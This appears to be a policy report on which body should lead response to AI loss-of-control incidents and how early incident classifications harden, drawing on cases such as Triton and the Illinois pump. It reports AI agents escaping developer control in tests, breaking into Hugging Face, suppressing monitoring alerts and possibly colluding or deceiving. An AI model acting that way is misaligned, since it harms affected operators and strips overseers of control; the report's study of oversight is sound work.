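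CISA has been conspicuously missing from public discussion of the task force. Experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. The agency helped write the October guidance on control incidents, so it still has a role in federal AI policy. In a letter on November 17, the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) urged the task force to convene CISA, NIST, developers and others to defend against AI-enabled cyber threats. The committee noted that banks have found unauthorised AI agents in customers' accounts and sometimes cannot tell whether an agent is working for the customer or is rogue.

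The Justice Department set up its own task force in November. It coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and is the department's main link to the White House group, as Dille reported in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (2026). That should help when a person has misused a model, but prosecutors can do less when nobody told the model to do what it did.

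The companies have made promises of their own. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose terms Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up partly as "police yourselves". Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines they accepted in December:

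| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

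None of these commitments establishes who takes charge in an emergency, and the auditors have no binding deadline. The internal teams could still be useful because a duty officer would have somebody to call. The accord is voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force.

Outside evaluators have gained more access than any regulator is publicly known to have. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's, and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently, although OpenAI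 can redact confidential material and ask for delays. The evaluators may understand a new incident sooner than any official could, but they are there at the companies' invitation and have no authority to stop a model.

### The candidates compared

The ratings below are judgements based on each body's powers and record up to December 2026. Two of the federal candidates are specialist centres within larger agencies: NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. In the secrecy column, "low" means the body can easily share findings with operators and the public.

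| Body | Power to compel access or shutdown | Technical skill | Speed | Independence from developers | Secrecy | Possible conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Narrow subpoenas, no power to stop a private model | High on networks, lower on models | Fast | Good | Low | Needs companies' goodwill to get information |
| FBI | Warrants, if a crime is probable | High on intrusions, lower on models | Fast | Good | High | Its success depends on finding an offender |
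| CAISSI | None | High on models | Untested in emergencies | Moderate, since it relies on their cooperation | Low | Also promotes innovation |
| NSA centre | None over private US developers | High | Fast | Good | Very high | Its parent agency has military uses for AI |
| White House task force | None in statute, but strong informal pressure | Borrowed from agencies | Fast when its leaders are interested | Uncertain | Moderate | Also protects US competitiveness |
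| Sector regulators | Over operators, rarely developers | High on equipment, low on models | Fast in their own sector | Good | Low | May have approved the operator's use of AI |
| New investigation board | Whatever Congress grants | It would have to recruit | Slow | High, if designed well | Low | Its experts may come from the laboratories |
| UK AI Security Institute | None | High | Fast in its own tests, otherwise untested | Moderate | Moderate | Runs risky tests itself |
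| EU AI Office | Can demand information and restrict or withdraw the most capable models | Moderate | Slow | Good | Moderate | May have missed the problem as regulator |

The FBI has the strongest powers of the American bodies, but those powers weaken as evidence grows that no human was responsible. CAISSI has the most relevant expertise but cannot compel anyone to act. In October, the NSA could only "strongly encourage" organisations to adopt the practices it had written with CAISSI and CISA. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) finds the same weakness in a June executive order on AI security, under which federal leverage rests on incentives and partnership. The order directs prosecutors to prioritise AI-enabled intrusions but relies on existing criminal statutes, so it does not address the problem of intent.

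The NSA centre would be valuable if foreign intelligence revealed that apparent misbehaviour was an attack. Otherwise it would be a poor lead, because the operators of other copies need a warning they can read without security clearance. The chair of the White House task force can telephone a chief executive and probably get a model paused that afternoon, without relying on any statute. That may be the most effective power any American official has at present, but it depends on how much attention the president's advisers are paying, and a company could refuse.

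There is some support for giving CISA the lead, though for a somewhat different job. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, describes an August report that proposes making CISA the lead agency for protecting AI models and data centres from cyber threats. Designating AI as critical infrastructure would also give the industry access to federal services and tools. That job is different from protecting a water company, for example, from an AI company's model. If CISA did both, it would sometimes have to treat a company it was helping as the source of the danger.

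In Europe, the AI Office has legal power over the model, which no American candidate has. But it is less suited to a Sunday morning emergency, and its powers don't cover most testing before release. The UK institute's staff can examine a misbehaving model but cannot compel a developer to cooperate. In July the institute was also the operator. It investigated itself openly, but another body should lead whenever the institute's own test caused the incident.

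### Proposals for an owner

The idea of a designated owner predates the incidents of 2026. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) considered a model escaping human control, the theft of model weights, and users getting a model to help with biological weapons. They argued that governments can prepare for such emergencies without knowing which will occur, as they do for terrorism and pandemics. They proposed a federal AI emergency unit, a hotline with trained staff, resident inspectors inside AI companies, regular drills, and a clearer division of responsibility among agencies.

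Parts of this now exist in altered form. Michael's reporting system resembles the hotline, and the embedded evaluators resemble the resident inspectors, except that the evaluators work for private organisations. The division of responsibility is still missing, though it needs little money and no new technology.

In RAND's 2025 report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found that companies' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation and no clear threshold for an emergency response. They recommended a shared definition, escalation protocols that developers rehearse, and protected channels for whistleblowers, and they suggested that governments consider mandatory reporting. They reasoned that containment may fail if a system has gained significant resources before anybody notices. The October guidance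 has since supplied a usable definition, at least for organisations that adopt it. Somani and colleagues also ask developers, AI institutes and government departments to coordinate better, which is sensible but leaves open who decides when they disagree.

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, gives one government agency much stronger powers. He reasons that AI may soon threaten thousands of lives at once, as nuclear power, aviation and some biological research can, so the incident rules in those fields are good templates. His scheme would work as follows:

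1. Before releasing an advanced model to the public, its developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument with evidence that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat.
2. Any event that weakens a claim in that case counts as an incident. The developer must notify the agency immediately, and within 24 hours of discovery at the latest.
3. The agency coordinates emergency containment if necessary.
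4. It then investigates, with access to the model and the developer's documents, and can require all relevant developers to make improvements.

The definition of an incident is the best part because it does not depend on the incident's cause. If a safety case includes the claim that a model cannot break out of its sandbox, a breakout weakens that claim whether an intruder, a fault or the model caused it. The developer can therefore report the breakout before investigating its cause.

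The scheme has two weaknesses. First, it covers only models that the public can use, so it would have missed the unreleased prototype behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use too, and after July that extension seems essential. Second, the same agency would investigate incidents and order changes, so it might later have to examine the failure of its own orders. In aviation, the NTSB investigates crashes and recommends changes, while a separate body, the Federal Aviation Administration, makes the rules and can ground aircraft.

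*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) is about how to stop a system that is already operating outside human control. Gruetzemacher divides such incidents into "accidental" ones, where control fails because of how systems interact, and "adversarial" ones, where the AI itself intentionally undermines human control. For accidents he recommends circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs designed for a quick reset, like the halts that stop trading when a stock market plunges. For adversarial cases he recommends planned escalation, from closer monitoring and isolation up to shutting down networks, data centres or even power supplies. The responses differ because an adversary adapts to each measure, while an accident stops once someone breaks the connections that sustain it.

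This is hard to apply in the first hours, because responders must know whether the system is deliberately resisting them, and Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework. He also restricts it to catastrophes, which the July intrusion was not. But responders can use the mildest circuit breakers without a diagnosis, since a cut-off works whatever the agent's motives, at least at first. His warning against lifting containment before removing the threat also fits July 7, when OpenAI resumed its tests with the same models. Only the president or a minister could authorise the more drastic steps, so the lead should be a body that can reach them quickly.

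METR's proposal concerns the slower job of finding the cause. After the Hugging Face intrusion, it called on AI companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The investigators would ask whether copies of the model colluded or deceived people, whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fix would work. They would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. In a thorough investigation, they might also retrain a model without some of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests a narrower one first to establish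 basic facts.

The replay experiments of summer 2026 overturned conclusions that Anthropic had drawn from reading transcripts, which supports METR's request to run the models. METR has run pilot projects with five large AI companies, works with the UK institute and gives technical support to the EU AI Office. This experience makes it one of the few organisations able to do the work, but it also means METR would often be investigating a partner. A public board with its own budget and the power to compel evidence would have less reason to worry about whether companies would invite it back.

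### The argument that cyber response is enough

Many security professionals doubt that misbehaving AI needs new arrangements. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Matt Hartman, a former senior CISA official, who says companies can monitor agents, restrict their permissions and detect unusual behaviour. These controls somewhat reduce speed and capability, but Hartman considers that a familiar trade-off in security. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, dismissed a warning from Anthropic's chief executive that a swarm of agents might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, partly because it included no explanation of how the agents would evade law enforcement.

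There is good evidence for letting existing cyber agencies lead. Hugging Face expelled the agents by closing flaws and replacing credentials before it knew what they were. Most known incidents began with ordinary failures, such as an open connection or a vulnerable server. A new agency would also take time to build and could confuse victims who already know to call CISA or the FBI.

Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, adds that the most capable models cannot copy themselves and run elsewhere, because they need specialised supercomputers that essentially exist only in data centres. If he is right, a lead agency has relatively few places to shut down. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face did their damage from OpenAI's own computers without needing to move the model, and stopping them at the source required somebody at OpenAI to act. Tait's argument also applies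 less to smaller open-weight models, which people can run on much cheaper machines.

The events at OpenAI in early July are the clearest evidence that cyber response alone is not enough. The company's responders repaired the compromised server, but agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests resuming. Somani and colleagues had concluded a year earlier that conventional cyber safeguards are essential but may be insufficient.

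The critics' position is also compatible with a designated lead. The experts Johnson interviewed questioned the companies' technical controls and the absence of federal oversight and truly independent review. Their case is strong against treating every incident as the start of a catastrophe, but weaker against asking an existing cyber agency to take responsibility for the model as well as the server.

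### The argument that liability law should handle it

A government could instead let courts punish developers whose models do harm, and trust the companies to take more care. California is testing this approach. On November 16, 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion, which he called "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). In this civil suit, the state does not need to prove that anyone intended a break-in. The suit alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, a claim normally used against conduct that interferes with the rights of a whole community.

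The suit has already produced information. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI told investigators its agents had escaped its control more than 80 times in tests, though it had made only 27 of these cases public. Bonta's office had served a subpoena on September 30. No voluntary scheme is known to have produced a comparable figure for any company. Bonta also wants court orders forcing OpenAI to change its practices, which the accord cannot do.

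*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. OpenAI also pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards. The objection to being singled out is reasonable, but it also suggests that suing one company will not fix the problem at the others.

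Liability law is much too slow for an emergency. The subpoena came 11 weeks after the intrusion ended, and the complaint came about four months after it ended. The penalties may also be small. At $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, 80 violations would cost $400,000, although a court could count violations differently and reach a far larger total. Court orders and the surrender of profits would probably matter more than these penalties.

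Lawsuits may also make companies less candid, because their disclosures can be used against them. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and its research on how hard capable models are to supervise. US law partly solves this problem in aviation by keeping the NTSB's accident reports out of civil suits for damages while leaving victims free to sue on other evidence. An AI investigation board could have a similar rule. Liability would then still deter carelessness, but companies would have less reason to fear reporting honestly.

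### A lead for the emergency and a board for the cause

CISA seems to be the best available choice for emergency lead in the United States, with CAISI supplying people who understand models. CISA already works with infrastructure operators, can share warnings widely and does not need to find a criminal. Congress would need to give it new powers to make a developer preserve and hand over records, and to order a temporary pause of a model, perhaps for 72 hours, with quick review by a judge. Sector regulators would keep control of their own services, so the water regulator would decide when the pumps return to automatic control. The White House could settle disputes and authorise drastic measures.

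A separate investigation board should then find the cause. It should be able to compel evidence and run the models, including unreleased ones, but leave orders and penalties to others. Because it would have no stake in the emergency response, it could also examine CISA's mistakes. It could borrow experts from evaluators such as METR, as long as nobody investigates a company that recently paid or hosted them.

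The drawback of this arrangement is that CISA would have to build expertise it largely lacks and would depend on CAISSI in the meantime. A cyber agency would also be an odd choice to lead if most future cases resemble the visa applications more than the Hugging Face intrusion. In that case, CAISSI or a new body would have a stronger claim.

Britain could keep its science department as lead for the model, give the institute's experts statutory access to developers' systems, and name a substitute department for incidents in the institute's own tests. The EU already has an authority with power over the most capable models, so it mainly needs an emergency desk at the AI Office, a link to national cyber authorities, and coverage of dangerous tests before release.

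Congress may take years to act, if it acts at all. In the meantime, the six companies that signed the accord could make a simpler promise in the internal standards due by January 31. Each would promise to have a contact who answers at any hour, has the authority to pause a model, and will pause it when CISA calls.

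## How early classifications stick, and what loosens them

In the invented example, the water company's duty officer first thought the incident was "probably an attack", but by evening had changed this to "probably the agent's own doing". First judgements are often harder to change in real incidents. Anthropic took six weeks to revise its view of its own models, and OpenAI's responders twice treated break-ins by their agents as smaller problems than they were.

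A mistaken classification can persist because the people who made it stop noticing evidence against it. It can also persist because the organisation that acted on it now controls the evidence, the staff and the public account, so people who doubt the classification can do little to change it. Training analysts to think more carefully might help with the first problem but does almost nothing about the second.

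### How a judgement hardens

The process usually starts with anchoring, in which an early estimate pulls later ones towards it, even if everybody knows it was a guess. An officer who has written down a 60% chance of an attack will tend to adjust that figure too little as evidence arrives. Confirmation bias then leads the officer to ask questions that assume an attack, such as who owns the outside address, and to take a gap in the logs as a sign that an intruder deleted something. Once an attack explains most of the evidence reasonably well, the officer may stop testing other explanations, which is called premature closure. By then, most of the evidence in the file is about intruders, because that is what people looked for.

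Background information can also affect what examiners observe in computer evidence, even though a log file is the same whoever opens it. In *A hierarchy of expert performance (HEP) applied to digital forensics*, Sunde and Dror (2021) gave examiners the same evidence file with different background information. Some received only basic facts about the case, while others also learned that the suspect had confessed, had a strong motive or might have been framed. Among the 53 examiners, who came from eight countries, those told of a motive recorded the most traces of evidence and those led to think the suspect innocent recorded the fewest, according to Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias*.

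The bias therefore affected what examiners noticed, before they interpreted it. They also agreed poorly with one another, so a single examiner's report would be unreliable even without a misleading story. The size of the effect is uncertain because only 53 people were divided among four groups, but its direction is a good reason not to label the water company's logs "suspected foreign intrusion" when sending them to an analyst.

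Medicine has studied premature closure for longer. *Diagnostic Error in Internal Medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) reviewed 100 cases of wrong, missed or delayed diagnosis. Errors of thinking contributed to 74 cases and organisational problems, such as poor communication, to 65, so many cases involved both. Premature closure was the most common single cause. That finding is a little less impressive because the reviewers knew each diagnosis had gone wrong, and almost anyone who settles on a wrong answer can be said to have stopped too early. The overlap between the two kinds of cause is more useful here because it suggests that correcting individuals' reasoning would leave much of the problem in place.

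AI incidents add a difficulty, because people's sense of who caused the harm depends on how the system is described. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five studies in which British and American participants read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts and rated each party's causal role from 0 to 100.

| Scenario | AI's rating | User's rating |
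|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking | 62 | 82 |
| User asks for money, and the AI chooses hacking | 80 | 51 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 78 | 48 |
| As in the second row, but with the AI described as a language model and a separate tool that acts | 69 | 25 |

The user did the same thing in the second and fourth scenarios, yet the user's rating halved when the description divided the AI into two parts. Adding a developer who had skipped security tests also lowered the user's rating, while the AI's hardly changed. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a human chose to hack, the human was rated above 92, compared with 80 for an AI that made the same choice.

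Participants knew from these scenarios who had done what, so their answers measure how people assign responsibility, not how well they diagnose an unknown origin. But a minister who reads a one-paragraph summary of an incident is in a similar position. Participants also barely distinguished an AI that chose a criminal method from one that chose its own goal, although the difference could matter a great deal to investigators.

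### How an institution hardens it

An organisation can stick with a wrong classification even if everyone in it reasons well. Suppose the police take over at the water company because an attack seems likely. They now decide which evidence to collect first, and they copy the servers an intruder might have used and leave the developer's replay until later. Some of the developer's records may expire before then.

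The police then restrict access to the file, for good reasons, and the people best able to recognise a misbehaving model can no longer read it. The NTSB had this problem when investigating TWA 800, because the FBI withheld another agency's report. The police also staff the investigation with intrusion specialists. Nobody has the job of testing the agent, so nobody produces evidence that it was responsible.

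Finally, once someone announces the classification publicly, neighbouring utilities change their passwords, diplomats start making calls, and withdrawing it becomes embarrassing. Anyone who doubts it must then produce stronger evidence than the police had at the start, with fewer people and less access. The main remedy is to investigate the possible explanations in parallel and share records between the investigations.

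### Three wrong first verdicts

None of these cases involved AI, but each turned on whether somebody had caused the harm deliberately.

| Case | First judgement | Later finding | Time to correction | What corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois water pump, 2011 | Foreign attack | No intrusion | 13 days | A second team read the logs and spoke to the contractor |
| Triton malware, 2017 | Mechanical fault | Attack | About nine weeks | A second, larger shutdown |
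| Oregon salmonella, 1984 | Contamination by infected restaurant workers | Deliberate poisoning | About a year | An accusation from inside the group responsible |

On November 8, 2011, a repairman looking into a failed pump at a small water district near Springfield, Illinois, found a five-month-old login from a Russian address in the control system's records. The district told the Environmental Protection Agency, and the information reached the state's terrorism and intelligence centre. Two days later, the centre reported in "Public Water District Cyber Intrusion" that an intruder had turned the control system on and off until the pump burned out.

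The username beside the Russian address belonged to Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped set up the system. Zetter (2011) writes in *Comedy of Errors Led to False ‘Water-Pump Hack’ Report* that he was on holiday in Russia when the district phoned and asked him to look at some data. Whoever wrote the report assumed that a hacker had stolen his password, and nobody phoned him to check. The report also treated months of glitches in the remote-access system as possible signs of the intrusion, but Mimlitz thought another contractor's changes to the network had caused them.

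ICS-CERT, the federal team for industrial control systems, learned of the report on November 16. It sent people to the site with the FBI, and on November 23 it announced that they had found no evidence of an intrusion. ICS-CERT's *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011) adds that analysis of the pump failure was still under way. Investigators were therefore able to withdraw the intrusion explanation before they had confirmed why the pump failed.

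The error was quick to correct because the logs survived, the key witness wanted to talk, and the second team had not written the first report. The institutions behind that report helped less. State police and federal officials each said the other was responsible for it, and the centre's internal review focused on how it had leaked.

The mistake in Illinois was to publish the suspicion of an attack as a finding when a phone call could have tested it. The suspicion itself was not foolish. Lyngaas's *Why US water systems are vulnerable to foreign cyberattacks* reports that hackers have more recently broken into water systems in a dozen US states, and that the FBI says some of the intrusions led to flooding and drops in pressure.

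**Triton.** The Petro Rabigh refinery in Saudi Arabia relies on safety controllers that shut down equipment when conditions become dangerous. In early June 2017, one of them halted operations for no obvious reason. Engineers blamed a mechanical problem, and the refinery restarted after a week. Intruders had tripped the controller by accident while planting malicious software, later named Triton, that could disable the plant's protection. Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) says the misdiagnosis gave the intruders another two months of unimpeded access.

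The people involved disagree about how the first check went wrong. Julian Gutmanis, who helped investigate the August shutdown, said Schneider Electric had examined the logs and mechanics of the controller it made and missed several warning signs. Schneider told Dark Reading (*Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known*, 2019) that it had not been on site. It said the refinery had removed the main processors and sent them to a laboratory in California, and that cutting their power had erased the memory that might have revealed an attack.

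Schneider also said its tests had found no fault in the components. That should have counted against a mechanical failure, because a working controller had just shut down a refinery. Instead, the result allowed the plant to restart. The tests could show only whether the controller worked, and nobody seems to have looked properly for a cause elsewhere.

The company's antivirus software had flagged traffic from a password-stealing tool, and someone had been connecting to engineering computers from the office network. Idaho National Laboratory counts 41 observable signs before the second shutdown and considers 14 of them relatively easy to notice, though such signs are easier to identify in hindsight.

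On August 4, six controllers shut down. This time the refinery suspected an intrusion, and engineers searched more widely and found the malware. Reclassifying the incident as an attack didn't settle who was responsible. According to E&E News, investigators could not at first rule out an insider, and traces of a hacking group linked to Iran then made Iran look like the prime suspect. In October 2018, the security firm FireEye linked the intrusion to a Russian research institute with high confidence.

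On September 17, 1984, a restaurant customer in The Dalles, a small town in Oregon, reported a stomach illness. Within weeks, investigators had identified 715 cases linked to ten restaurants. They traced the outbreak to salad bars and suspected that infected workers had contaminated the food. In a letter dated January 18, 1985, the public health agency CDC reported no epidemiological evidence of deliberate contamination (printed in the Congressional Record's *The Town That Was Poisoned/Centers for Disease Control*, 1985).

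There was good reason to suspect the workers. The larger wave of illness began on September 22, and seven of the eight restaurants affected only by that wave had at least one worker who was ill by September 20. But investigators could not find out how the workers had become infected. The ten restaurants shared no supplier, and inspectors found only minor hygiene violations, which could not plausibly have caused such a large outbreak.

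Several of the restaurants had also served salads at private banquets, made by the usual staff from the usual ingredients, and none of the banquet groups reported illness. CDC's investigators suggested that this was because banquet salad bars offered fewer items and stayed open for less time. That was possible, but the finding was also consistent with someone contaminating the public salad bars, an explanation not pursued in the letter.

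In February 1985, the Oregon congressman James Weaver objected that workers might also have been victims, since they had fallen ill at the same times as customers. His speech, reproduced by the Cult Education Institute as *The town that was poisoned*, did not change the official view. That view changed in September 1985, when the leader of a nearby religious commune publicly accused some of his former aides. Police then found a matching strain of salmonella in the commune's laboratory. Members had poisoned the salad bars as part of a plan to influence a county election.

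The wrong explanation did little harm to the medical response. On September 25, health officials had recommended closing the salad bars, and new cases fell sharply. But the poisoners remained free for another year.

The original investigators in these cases never corrected themselves by rereading the evidence they already had. Rereading may still work sometimes, because errors caught quickly seldom become well known. The cases also exclude errors that nobody caught, so we can't tell from them how often first judgements are wrong or which direction of error is most common.

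### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, devised a method called analysis of competing hypotheses to help analysts avoid settling on an explanation too early. The analyst lists every plausible explanation across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. The analyst sets aside evidence that fits every explanation, prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it rather than the one with the most for it, and checks whether the result depends on one or two doubtful items.

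Here is how it might have looked in Illinois, using facts that investigators could have established within a day or two.

| Evidence | Intruder used a stolen password | Contractor damaged the pump remotely | Pump failed by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pump burned out | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| The contractor's account logged in from Russia | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
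| Remote access had been unreliable for months | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Five months passed between the login and the failure | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| The logs show nobody switching the system on and off | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Items against | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The first three items in the table, including the alarming Russian login, don't rule out any of the explanations. The mundane items at the bottom are the ones that narrow down the explanations. The table also shows that a useful next step is to ask Mimlitz where he was in June, which would help to separate the first explanation from the other two.

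But the method discards information. A Russian login is compatible with an innocent pump failure but much more likely after an intrusion, and marking it "consistent" with both explanations hides that difference. Counting the items against each explanation also gives a weak objection the same weight as a decisive one. The probability calculation used for provisional classifications handles both problems better, if the officer can estimate the likelihoods. An attacker can defeat either method by planting evidence of a fault.

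Trials of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses have been discouraging. Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, asked 24 people to judge what had caused an explosion on the US battleship Iowa, with possible causes including an accident and sabotage. The method reduced confirmation bias only among participants with no experience of intelligence analysis. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not. Those trained in it skipped some of the steps. The evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate.

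Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, also found that analysts using the method were slightly less accurate than colleagues who used no particular method, although they were better at judging which information was useful. The two papers share authors and probably describe the same experiment, so they should count as one trial. Correcting each analyst's probabilities to add up properly and then averaging them across analysts cut the error by 61%.

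An officer can still use the table to find the next test, but shouldn't treat its bottom row as a verdict. The averaging result is a reason to reach the verdict by combining the estimates that two or three people write down separately at the start.

### Reviews, second teams and open wording

A scheduled review works only if people do something different when they meet. Mamede and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of Availability Bias and Reflective Reasoning on Diagnostic Accuracy*, had 36 trainee doctors diagnose cases that resembled ones they had recently seen but had different causes. The resemblance misled the more experienced trainees. The trainees' accuracy improved when they went back over the cases with a structured procedure, listing the findings for and against each diagnosis. But Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014), in *The Etiology of Diagnostic Errors*, found that 204 trainees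 told to be slow and thorough did almost exactly as well as those told to be quick.

The difference may be that the first group had a specific task and the second had only advice. An experiment on anchoring is consistent with this. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, asked German car experts to value a used car after somebody had suggested a price. The suggestion influenced them less, but still somewhat, if they first had to give reasons why it might be wrong.

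A review of an AI incident should therefore include a question that tests the current explanation, such as what investigators ought to have found by now if it were right. At Petro Rabigh in June 2017, the answer would have been a broken part. At the water company, a day of searching for an intruder should have turned up a suspicious login, a planted document or at least a way in. If it hasn't, the officer should lower the probability of an attack, and lower it further if the search was thorough.

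A second team that doesn't know the first verdict is probably the best protection against biased observation. This idea follows directly from the forensic experiment, which tested for the bias but didn't try this remedy. According to Simply Forensic's *A study shows Digital forensics experts prone to bias*, Sunde and Dror recommend giving examiners only the background they need for their task and testing them with fake cases mixed into their normal work. For the water company, the second team would get the logs, the agent's permissions and a list of its normal duties, but not the police theory or the name of a suspected country.

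Keeping a second team unaware of the first team's theory will be difficult once the theory is in the newspapers, so the second team should start on the first day. It also needs the original records, because an examiner's report is unlikely to reveal evidence the examiner overlooked. In Norway and Britain, colleagues who check digital forensic work tend to read only the report. A different answer from the second team is a reason to compare the evidence line by line, but it doesn't prove that the first team was biased, because examiners often disagree even without misleading background information.

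Changing how early findings are worded is the easiest remedy and the least tested. The title of the Illinois report stated the conclusion, and nothing warned readers that the claim was preliminary. In Oregon, the January 1985 letter reported no epidemiological evidence of deliberate contamination. CDC's *Forensic Epidemiology Case Study III*, a training exercise based on the outbreak, states that investigators could neither prove nor rule out intent. Both statements can be true of the same evidence, but the second gives police a reason to keep investigating.

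A good incident title describes what happened, such as "Unexplained pressure changes and data transfer", and the origin goes on a dated line below. The experiments by Carro and Lagnado also suggest describing the system the same way in every update, because splitting it into more components partway through could shift suspicion without new evidence. Careful wording won't help much if the lead agency has already decided where to send its staff.

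### The cost of staying undecided

Keeping every explanation open costs money. Idaho National Laboratory estimates that Petro Rabigh lost about $938,000 in revenue during the ten-day shutdown in August, which seems low for a company with annual sales of more than $9 billion. If managers had kept the refinery closed in June to look for an intruder, they would have been paying for a search that most controller faults don't need.

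At the water company, the costs of manual pumping and a second team grow each day the incident stays unclassified. Delay also helps anyone with something to hide, since records expire and witnesses forget, and it gives any intruder who has access more time to use it. Responders can limit the harm by taking precautions that don't depend on the incident's origin, but they can't restart the agent or give other operators specific advice until they commit to a classification.

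The officer should therefore stop waiting when no result expected before the next review could change the decision. If the developer's replay is three weeks away and the choice of lead is due tonight, the officer should choose on the present evidence and write down which replay result would reverse the choice. The second team can continue with fewer people. At Petro Rabigh, restarting in June might have been defensible if somebody had kept investigating why a working controller had stopped the plant.
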